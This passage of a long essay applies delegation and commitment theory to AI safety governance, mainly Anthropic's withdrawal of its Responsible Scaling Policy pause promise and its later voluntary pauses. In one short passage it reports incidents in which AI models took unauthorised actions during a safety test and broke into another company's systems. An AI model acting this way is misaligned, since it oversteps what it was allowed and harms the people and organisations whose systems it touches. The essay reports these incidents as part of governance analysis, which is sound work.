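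The less the founders know about the right level, the more bias they can accept in better-informed successors, and a large information advantage can justify trusting quite biased ones. If the founders could narrow the right level down to a range of 0.2, say from 0.4 to 0.6, a bias of 0.1 would be enough to make a fixed level best. Even a slight bias may therefore be too much when successors know only a little more than the founders.

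The founders don't need a minimum level of risk in this example, because it could only push up leaders who already go too high. They also shouldn't forbid a range in the middle. If they banned everything between 0.4 and 0.6, leaders with a bias of 0.1 who wanted one of those levels would move to the nearer end, half of them up and half down. The average loss in those cases would rise from 0.0100 to 0.0133. But this depends on every level being equally likely, and *Random Cap* (2026) points out that the best rule may not be a cap under other assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

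### Saving for later when emergencies may happen

The agent can also be the principal's own later self. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005), Amador, Werning and Angeletos study someone who wants to save but expects to feel tempted to spend. She could lock all her savings away, but she may fall ill or find that the roof leaks, and only her later self will know how badly she needs the money. If an outsider could verify that need, she could write an exception for emergencies into the contract, as the savers on Mindanao did with their hospital bills.

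Suppose she has 900 to divide between spending and saving. The urgency of her needs, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Her earlier self values the result at θ × log(spending) + log(savings). Her later self agrees about θ but gives savings only 0.8 of their proper weight, so she spends as much as her earlier self would if the urgency were θ/0.8. When θ is 1.1, she spends as if it were 1.375, which is within the possible range, but when θ is 1.4, she spends as if it were 1.75, which is more than any possible level of urgency would justify.

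Amador and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Once θ passes 1.2, she spends more than her earlier self could approve in any case, so she loses nothing by treating all those cases alike. The best minimum applies from a somewhat lower point, here θ = 1. At that point she behaves as if θ were 1.25, which is the average of the values from 1 to 1.5. Northlight's cap similarly equals the average right level in the cases where it applies. She would then spend 500 and save 400, which sets the minimum. In the worst emergency her earlier self would have wanted her to save only 360, but without the minimum she would have saved 313.

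A minimum savings requirement is enough on its own if greater needs don't become rare too quickly. Where her later self is still free to choose, the likelihood of a need can fall by up to 6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in θ if her later self gives savings 0.8 of their weight, and by up to 3 per cent if she gives them half. If it falls any faster, she can do better by also forbidding some middling amounts of spending. A later self who wanted to spend one of those amounts would have to spend more or less instead, and would usually spend less because smaller needs are much more common.

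Strong temptation can remove the case for flexibility. If θ could only be 0.8 or 1.2, and her later self gave savings less than two-thirds of the weight she gives them now, she should settle the amount in advance. Any arrangement that let her spend more in an emergency would tempt her to spend too much when there wasn't one.

The same mathematics applies when the later decision-maker is someone else. Amador and colleagues apply it to citizens who write a constitution for governments that value public spending more than the citizens do. The minimum level of savings then becomes a maximum level of spending. Northlight's founders could use the same reasoning to work out what they stood to gain from limiting their successors, but it would not establish whether they had any right to impose the limit.

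### A central bank that wants what the public wants

A central bank may need a cap even if it shares the public's aims completely. Workers and employers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Inflation slightly above that level then reduces unemployment, so a well-meaning bank is tempted to create it. But people see this coming and ask for higher wages, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment. This is time inconsistency again, but the harm comes from what other people expect the bank to do.

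Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, consider a central bank that also has information about the economy that nobody else can check. A fixed inflation target would prevent the bank from using this information, but without any limits the bank could claim every year that this information justifies a stimulus. They conclude that society only needs to cap inflation, and that the cap should be lower if the temptation to stimulate the economy is large compared with the bank's private information.

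Athey and colleagues give an example in a 2002 version of the paper that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the bank's private information can move the ideal inflation target by up to 2 points either way, with every value equally likely. A bank that could commit itself would move inflation by half as much, since it also cares about unemployment. If the temptation to inflate adds 1 point, a bank with full discretion responds to its information in the same way, but inflation is always 1 point too high. The cap prevents some of this excess inflation, but it sometimes stops the bank from responding to its information. Once the temptation reaches 2 points, the cap always applies, so the bank has no discretion.

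This simple answer depends on how people form their expectations. The economist Bennett McCallum objected that people also consider future inflation when making decisions. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2017), in *The Optimal Degree of Monetary-Discretion in a New Keynesian Model*, add this to the model and find that the bank needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and that both should change with its earlier promises. If the limits had to stay the same, the best ones would be so wide that they never affected the bank.

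None of this would be necessary if the bank had no private information, because society could tie its policy to published figures. Northlight's chief executive may have a similar solution. The directors need to worry about the chief executive's bias only to the extent that they must take the data on trust. If independent biologists can examine the data and agree on what it shows, the directors can rely on their judgment instead of the chief executive's.

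### Letting leaders override a rule at a price

In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker keeps inflation low in ordinary times but does too little when the economy suffers a severe shock. The government can override the banker, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty is large enough to deter the government in ordinary times but not in a crisis. The banker knows this and gives way in a crisis, so the government doesn't need to use its power.

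Northlight's founders could also put a price on overriding their rule. Suppose the company must pause whenever its test raises the alarm, unless its leaders give up several years' bonuses to proceed. As before, proceeding is worth +10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, but these leaders count that −100 as only −1. Out of 100 models, 26 set off the alarm. Of those, 8 are safe, and the leaders can recognise 4 of the 8. Proceeding is worth 10 to them in each of those 4 cases and an average of 1 in the other 22.

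If there were no penalty for overriding the rule, the later decision-makers would always proceed, and the average result would be −12. A strict rule gives an average of 5.2. With a penalty of 5, they override only in the 4 cases where they know the model is safe, which raises the average to 5.6, minus a small amount for the penalty.

The price works because even these leaders gain more from a safe model than from a dangerous one. If they expected the same profit from both, perhaps because they would have left before anything went wrong, any price low enough to allow the 4 good overrides would also allow the 22 bad ones. An override can also undermine a promise made partly to influence rivals. If rivals expect Northlight to use it, they have less reason to slow down, and their progress then gives Northlight a reason to use it.

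### How well an AI developer fits the model

The founders can predict the direction of their successors' bias but not its size. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep releasing better models, but nobody writing a safety policy in 2023 could have translated that incentive into a value for b.

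Not knowing the size of the bias may do less damage than one might expect. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The best single cap is about 0.71, which is closer to the best cap for the larger bias. The average loss is 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the founders could learn b before setting the cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* also finds that a single cap for every agent is best if the principal's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error.

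Beshears, Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pensions in *Optimal Illiquidity* (2023). A government that can't tell which savers are most tempted to spend early does nearly as well as possible by giving everyone one account they can use freely and another they can't touch until retirement. The locked account helps the most tempted people a great deal and does the others little harm. This suggests that founders who are unsure how biased their successors will be should prepare mainly for the more biased ones.

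It matters more if the founders can't say how likely each level of danger is, and in 2026 they may have had very little idea. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the principal must then essentially choose between full discretion and a fixed decision, unless it is willing to draw the limits at random. *Random Cap* finds that a suitable random cap does better than any fixed one. Northlight's directors might have trouble explaining to their staff why the safety limit was set by lottery.

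Squared error also treats too much caution as just as bad as too much risk. The founders would probably disagree, since too much caution costs them sales and too much risk might cause an epidemic. If overshooting is 25 times as bad as undershooting by the same amount, the best cap for leaders with a bias of only 0.1 falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

### When the founders are the biased ones

Loss in these models is defined by what the principal wants, so it leaves out any harm that comes from the principal wanting the wrong thing. Suppose that, compared with what would be best for the public, Northlight's founders are too cautious by 0.1 and their successors too bold by 0.1. The founders see their successors as too bold by 0.2, so they set a cap of 0.7. The average loss to the public is then 0.015, compared with 0.010 if they had set no cap.

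*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that some earlier calls for caution were mistaken in this way. It concludes that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason seems stronger than the first, since the absence of harm does not show that the risk was worth taking.

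Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show how the absence of harm can mislead. They model a developer that learns in private about a technology's dangers and always wants to go somewhat further than the regulator, who has no idea what the developer might learn. The regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by charging a fixed fee at the start, adding no further tax as work proceeds, and imposing a hard limit. Below the limit, the regulator can trust a developer's decision to stop, because if the keener party has lost confidence, the regulator would have too.

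The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, which is enough confidence to keep the developer going but not enough to satisfy the regulator. Suppose Northlight's leaders start with a 20 per cent chance that their model is dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a visible accident each month. After a year without accidents, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 12 per cent. The founders would want to stop if the chance were above 9 per cent, but leaders who count the harm as 30 instead of 100 will accept up to 25 per cent. They will therefore continue all year, becoming a little more confident each month as they reason correctly from the evidence.

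Koh and Sanguanmoo want the regulator to move the limit as it learns more, but not merely because the developer has grown more confident. For Northlight, this means that the virus test data should change the limit once somebody outside the company's leadership has learnt something from it. The chief executive's confidence, even if sincere, should not change the limit.

### Limits that leaders can avoid

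In all these models of delegation, the agent cannot exceed the cap. If Northlight's leaders can raise it whenever they reach it, they have full discretion and the loss is b² again. Some companies have not said where their limit is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer's commitment to "pause development when necessary" and asks for more detail on what would trigger a pause. If leaders decide for themselves when a pause is necessary, any bias they have will affect the decision.

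The standard models also involve only one choice, such as how much to save or how high inflation should be. An AI developer decides how strong a model to train, how well to protect its weights, who may use it, and how much of the company's own research it may do unsupervised. If the cap covers only training, leaders under pressure can take more risk with the models they already have. A cap on all of these choices would be much harder to write, and the results for a single choice would no longer be a reliable guide to it.

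Rivals complicate this further, because using a single scale means assuming that the world is safer when a company does less. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. If Northlight stops and its rival doesn't, the danger can keep growing. A chief executive who wants to stay ahead of a reckless rival is in effect claiming that the top of the scale is safer. The founders can't answer that claim by capping the scale, and they know less about the rivals of 2028 than the chief executive does.

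Finally, in the basic model the agent already has the information, whereas testing an AI system takes months of work. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) studies an agent who must work to learn the facts and will do so only if they might change what the agent is allowed to do. The principal may then do best to forbid whatever the agent would choose without investigating. At Northlight, that could mean forbidding the leaders to continue at their usual pace without evidence about the model, but allowing them to go faster or slower if they had it. Leaders who must pause whatever they discover have much less reason to investigate. If the founders had made their promise unconditional, the chief executive might never have collected the data on the virus test, and the company would still be relying on a bad test.

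## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic made a promise much like that of the fictional Northlight, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. The company explained that its tests had turned out less clear than it expected, that no company could put some safeguards in place alone, and that rivals might not wait. Some critics replied that it had broken its word. Both sides have argued in enough detail for the case to test the ideas discussed so far.

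### From the first version to the third

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic would pause if a model was going to reach the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready.

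Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it hoped to understand the dangers better by the time it needed those definitions. Its leaders in 2023 therefore promised to wait for safeguards that later leaders would have to specify.

The first version had a narrow escape clause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.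 This was a large change because careless competitors are much more common than imminent catastrophes.

Anthropic also made smaller changes. In version 2.0 it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, after admitting that its latest round had been three days late. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, relaxed the ASL-3 security standard just before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models later that month. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but under the new version it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders in general from stealing a model. Anthropic calls this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0, thinks that stopping expert employees with authorised access was never realistic in the time available.

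Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it had always kept the power to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's board used its power of amendment to remove the pause promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the strictest of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company would argue for but could not "commit to following" alone. Anthropic kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it will grade itself on but does not regard as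 hard commitments. In its new Risk Reports, the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

A smaller promise to delay remains in an appendix. It covers "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it cannot yet make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. Neither condition holds if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if others fell short, and now starts from a lower one, which it will raise if others do or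 if it has a clear lead.

The company has revised the policy four more times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. In version 3.3 it changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent policy changes on matters such as thresholds, redactions and review, but none that restores the old promise.

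### Whether anyone was bound

Oliver Habryka, a critic who had wanted governments to slow AI development directly, thought the policy had bound nobody. He argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the conditions for a pause at any time. In his view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders would still think it was a good idea when the moment came, and the policy did not state that condition. Habryka thought the company should have presented the policy as a description of its current intentions.

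Employees had apparently described it quite differently. Habryka recalls them telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast. He had asked about another promise he believed the company had made, not to advance the state of the art in AI. They disputed that promise but contrasted it with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but Karnofsky agrees that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was bound to the mast, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

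One defender of the policy replied that the text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a separate question. On this view, a company violates its policy if it secretly trains a model that the policy forbids, but not if it first publishes a new policy using a procedure it has always described, in which case everyone can see the change and criticise it. Karnofsky adds that nobody involved found the change easy, since he began pressing for it in February 2025 and it took a year to get through.

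Changing a promise openly is much better than breaking it secretly, but people who relied on it can still lose out. Suppose a landlord promises a tenant not to raise the rent for five years, but reserves the right to revise his promises. In the third year he revises this one and raises the rent. A tenant who turned down another flat because of the promise is worse off, even though the landlord followed his procedure exactly. If Anthropic's promise was only a rule for itself, amending it wronged nobody, as Hobbes would have agreed, but if the company made the promise to other people, it can't release itself through a procedure that doesn't require their consent.

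Much therefore depends on whether other people relied on the promise. Some critics of version 3.0 said that people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky expects this is partly true but was surprised by how few details anyone gave about who had promised what and who had made plans as a result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, provides some indirect evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He doesn't name the pause promise as one of these practices. But if even a few good researchers came because of that promise, Madison's point about inherited improvements suggests that Anthropic owed them something.

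The promise influenced Anthropic even though the company could change it. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it awkward for any of them to hold it up. The prospect of embarrassment was enough to make the company build difficult safeguards, but not enough to make it accept a pause that might last for years.

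Unlike most of John's savers, Anthropic may have chosen a weak penalty deliberately. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, says a large voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He wanted policies that would push companies to improve their safeguards and give governments something to copy. If Anthropic's leaders thought the same in 2023, the penalty was about right for their private aims but much too small to enforce the promise many readers believed they had made.

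### Karnofsky's case for giving up the promise

Karnofsky thinks people should judge the change on its merits, without assuming from the start that loosening a promise is dishonourable. Some critics replied that he and Amodei both stood to make a lot of money from the company's success, in Karnofsky's case through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. This financial interest is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

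He argues that good conditions for a pause are hard to state in advance, because whether a lone pause would help depends on the political climate, what evidence of danger the company can show, and who will believe it. A company that guesses these things wrong may have to do something burdensome that nobody thinks useful. He gives the ASL-3 security standard as a mild example. It led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its network, and he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have guarded against many more kinds of attack.

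This is a strong objection to fixing every detail years ahead. However, Karnofsky mentions a private document describing the circumstances that he thinks would call for the company to pause alone. He could presumably publish this list, and says he may. Even a rough version would let outsiders notice if those circumstances arrived and the company did not pause. The objection is also much weaker against a promise like Northlight's second draft, which settled who would decide and left them to judge the evidence.

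Karnofsky next argues that the people who designed these policies in 2023, including himself, wrongly expected a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon was low. More than nine months later, after much further research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

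The company does seem to have learned this only by trying. But unclear evidence doesn't show that a model is safe. With the figures in the Northlight example, pausing was the right choice whenever the chance of danger was above about 9 per cent, which is far short of proof. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in 2025 when it adopted the safeguards without waiting to be sure. As the company says, the ambiguity made it harder to persuade rivals and governments to act, but Anthropic could still decide what to do with its own models.

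A better version of Karnofsky's point concerns how a pause would end. If an unclear result can start a pause, and no study can clear it up within a reasonable time, the company may have to wait indefinitely. The founders could have dealt with this by setting a date for review, and they would then have had much less reason to abolish the pause.

Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic could not have met some of the requirements in time. Readers generally understood the old policy to mean that, at the next level of danger, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

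A critic can answer that the promise was written for this situation. Northlight's founders promised to wait if the security was not ready, so learning that it will not be ready is a reason to start waiting. The problem was also foreseeable. Karnofsky recalls that, when he first promoted these policies, he already thought this kind of security unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but hoped that companies would "figure something out". He did not yet work at Anthropic, so his doubts are little evidence of what its leaders knew.

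To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cites RAND, an American research institute, which has described five levels of security for model weights and judged the highest, SL5, to be "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to SL4. RAND's judgement about SL5 therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic could not have met the standard it had promised, though Karnofsky doubts that it could have done so quickly.

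In place of these requirements, he offers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He compares them to a runner's personal best, which makes the runner go faster than chasing the world record would. There is a little evidence that they work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared its findings with the combined findings of outsiders who are paid rewards for theirs. The company had aimed for the system to match or beat the outsiders by January 2027, and it met that goal in October 2026. But a company that chooses its goals partly because it expects to reach them will reach many of them, and this result doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a goal that turned out to require a pause.

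### Honest tests and costly alarms

Karnofsky argues that the promise made it harder to be honest about danger. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

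On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, which it had defined as doing all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. It said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but would not in itself have forced a pause. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky could cite this as an example of the strain that the old rules created, but a critic could say that the company changed a rule that was about to apply.

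But removing the consequence also leaves leaders free to ignore alarms. In the Northlight example, an alarm that the staff hide does as much damage as one that the leaders ignore. If the founders abolish the compulsory pause, the staff may report every alarm, but the company is better off only if its leaders ignore honest alarms less often than its staff would have hidden them.

It isn't obvious why the leaders would, since the pressure on the staff came largely from the cost of a pause, which the leaders would face too. Honest reports also let governments and the public respond. That is a large part of the case for version 3.0, but it depends on somebody outside the company acting on the reports.

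If self-assessment created the pressure to shade the findings, the natural remedy would have been to keep the pause and have someone outside the company do the assessment. The bank on Mindanao, similarly, did not rely on smokers to report whether they had quit. Karnofsky thinks few suitable assessors exist, since they need expertise, access to secrets and no ties to a company whose employees know most people in the field. That was an obstacle in early 2026. But the new reports also need honest assessors, and Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

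### Rivals as a reason and as a temptation

Karnofsky's remaining argument is about competitors, and Anthropic makes it central to version 3.0. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. The company that paused would look deluded to politicians who saw no clear evidence of danger, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejects promising to pause alone but doesn't rule out doing so in some future situations.

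But competitive pressure is the temptation that the promise was supposed to resist, since nobody needs a binding promise to pause when pausing has no downside. The existence of rivals was hardly new, either. METR discussed reckless ones in 2023, and Anthropic's first escape clause shows that its leaders had considered them and decided that only an extreme emergency would justify an exception. Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new in 2026 and did not prompt the change.

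If the founders had foreseen only that competitors would exist, and later leaders found that a pause would make those competitors more dangerous, that finding would count as new information. But there is little evidence for it. Karnofsky declines to name the companies he has in mind, and Anthropic says that the situation it fears has "not yet arisen". The surviving promise to delay counts in the company's favour. It applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, so the argument about rivals has no force, and leaders who only wanted to be free of all restraint would have had no reason to keep it. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead, and the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has one.

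Anthropic rewrote the policy even though it already had a broad escape clause. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company needed the clause and then invoking it. He decided against this partly because staff would have had to work to two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also feared that nobody would be alarmed, and that other developers would learn that they could drop such promises once they became inconvenient, though they may have learned that anyway. Invoking the clause would at least have committed Anthropic to pressing the government for regulation as it relaxed its safeguards. By changing the policy beforehand, the company avoided having to say that a particular model had crossed a threshold and that it was going ahead regardless.

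Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had mixed views of the change. They disliked it at first because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and because a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies continuing would get less attention. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without copying the new reports. They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if it really believes that only collective action can solve the problem.

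They became more positive after studying the details. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow in practice.

Their conclusion is reasonable if Anthropic was never going to pause, which they already thought likely. But by this reasoning, the less people believed a promise, the easier it is to withdraw, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rely on a company's promises. The reasoning also assumes that the leaders' unwillingness to pause was fixed. A company's founders make a promise like this hoping to change what later leaders are willing to do, for instance by choosing an enforcer or a heavier penalty. Anthropic could have strengthened the promise instead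 of dropping it.

### Pausing without a promise

Within months, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The pause followed two incidents. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some of its own training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions".

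Before these incidents, Anthropic had also suggested a global arrangement for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. The leading developers would all take part and prove that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the company meant it and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

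On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced something closer to what the 2023 policy had described. Anthropic had decided that it needed better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it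 has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

No promise to pause compelled Anthropic to do this. Its leaders looked at their safeguards, judged them inadequate and waited, much as Northlight's founders would have wanted. This counts against the simplest form of distrust, the belief that leaders who are free to continue always will. It also suggests that they did not think a short pause would be disastrous, even if rivals carried on.

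The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will make little difference to when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the median effect at two to three days but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A developer that stops one large training run can keep doing the research that improves the next, so most of its progress continues. Lifland would expect a larger effect from Anthropic's separate experiment, in which it waits 14 days before using new models in its own research, if the company kept that up.

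The estimate measures how much the delay slows AI down, but Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Six weeks could be useful for that even if they did not postpone dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside the company can yet say how much safer the next model will be as a result. Some readers of the announcement wondered whether the pause was real, since a company that had just finished one round of pretraining might need its computers for later stages anyway. Another reader thought such a deception would be so serious that an employee would expose it.

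### What outsiders can conclude about later leaders

Amodei led the company both when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, while Karnofsky was the newcomer. The case is therefore limited evidence of how successors treat a promise they inherit. If people who had made the promise and received the credit for it found it this hard to keep, their successors would presumably feel less attached to it.

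The later pauses show that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks. The old promise could have required a delay of years, and they withdrew it largely for that reason. The short pauses are some evidence that they would accept a much longer one without a binding promise, but not enough to rely on. Amodei still describes a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He adds that if Anthropic stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so they would also judge whether it had been met.

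Outsiders also struggle to infer the leaders' motives from their actions. In October 2026 the campaigner Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei replied that the policy had needed more flexibility, and that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that many of those decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them in ways the public could not see. If so, the company's good record is weaker evidence of what it will do when it is free to choose.

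In the example of the woman's dental appointment, the question was whether the earlier decision-maker would also have changed her mind if shown the same facts. Anthropic's leaders in 2023 would probably have rewritten their thresholds if they had known how ambiguous the tests would be, and they might have been less ambitious about security. It is much less likely that they would have dropped the pause on learning that competitors would keep going, since they had already considered competitors and made an exception only for an emergency. The new information is therefore a stronger reason to change what triggers the pause than to remove the pause itself.

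Anthropic's leaders made both changes at once, and the people the promise was meant to restrain judged whether the reasons were good enough. If an outside body had needed to consent, Karnofsky could have shown it the laboratory results and the estimates of how long the security would take. The body might well have agreed to new thresholds, and then asked him for better evidence about the rivals.

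## Ways of binding that leave room for later knowledge

Anthropic's leaders replaced a fixed rule with broad discretion, but founders have other options, some of which AI developers and legislators are already trying. These options all let later leaders use what they have learnt while making it harder for them to act on a bad motive. They differ in how much harm they do if the later leaders are right and how much protection they give if those leaders are wrong.

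### Making leaders wait

A delay postpones a decision without settling it. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would try one as an experiment. After training each model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, and letting an agency lengthen the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next with no human involvement or understanding.

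The wait begins without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous, which avoids the trouble Anthropic had with ambiguous tests. But somebody must decide which models the wait applies to. If Northlight made its model 3 per cent better every week, the model would be about 43 per cent better after twelve weeks, although no single week's improvement would look like a significant advance.

A 14-day wait delays leaders who judge well, though they may learn something from the tests they run in that time. It gives leaders who have panicked over a rival's launch a chance to calm down, which is why Waldron suggested compulsory delays for frightened parliaments. But leaders under steady commercial pressure will still feel it when the wait ends, so a wait can restrain them only if other people use it to find out what is happening and object. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports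 to comment within 30 days, so a reviewer who took that long over a new model would finish after the 14 days had ended. A 60-day wait would leave a month after the review to respond.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waits would slow AI down. Lifland generously assumes that the legal wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The legal wait would then delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

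Lifland welcomes both waits but would like a longer one, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei seems to think far less time would be enough. A wait of two or three months may be long enough for outsiders to check a company's judgement, but it is too short to solve a hard problem in security or alignment. Northlight's security team needs eight months, so a 90-day wait would end with five months of work still to do.

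### A second signature

A company can also require more people to approve a decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each Risk Report and decide whether development may go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since version 3.0 of the policy, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if an argument from marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. A company makes this argument when it plays down the danger of its own models because other companies' models would pose much of that danger anyway.

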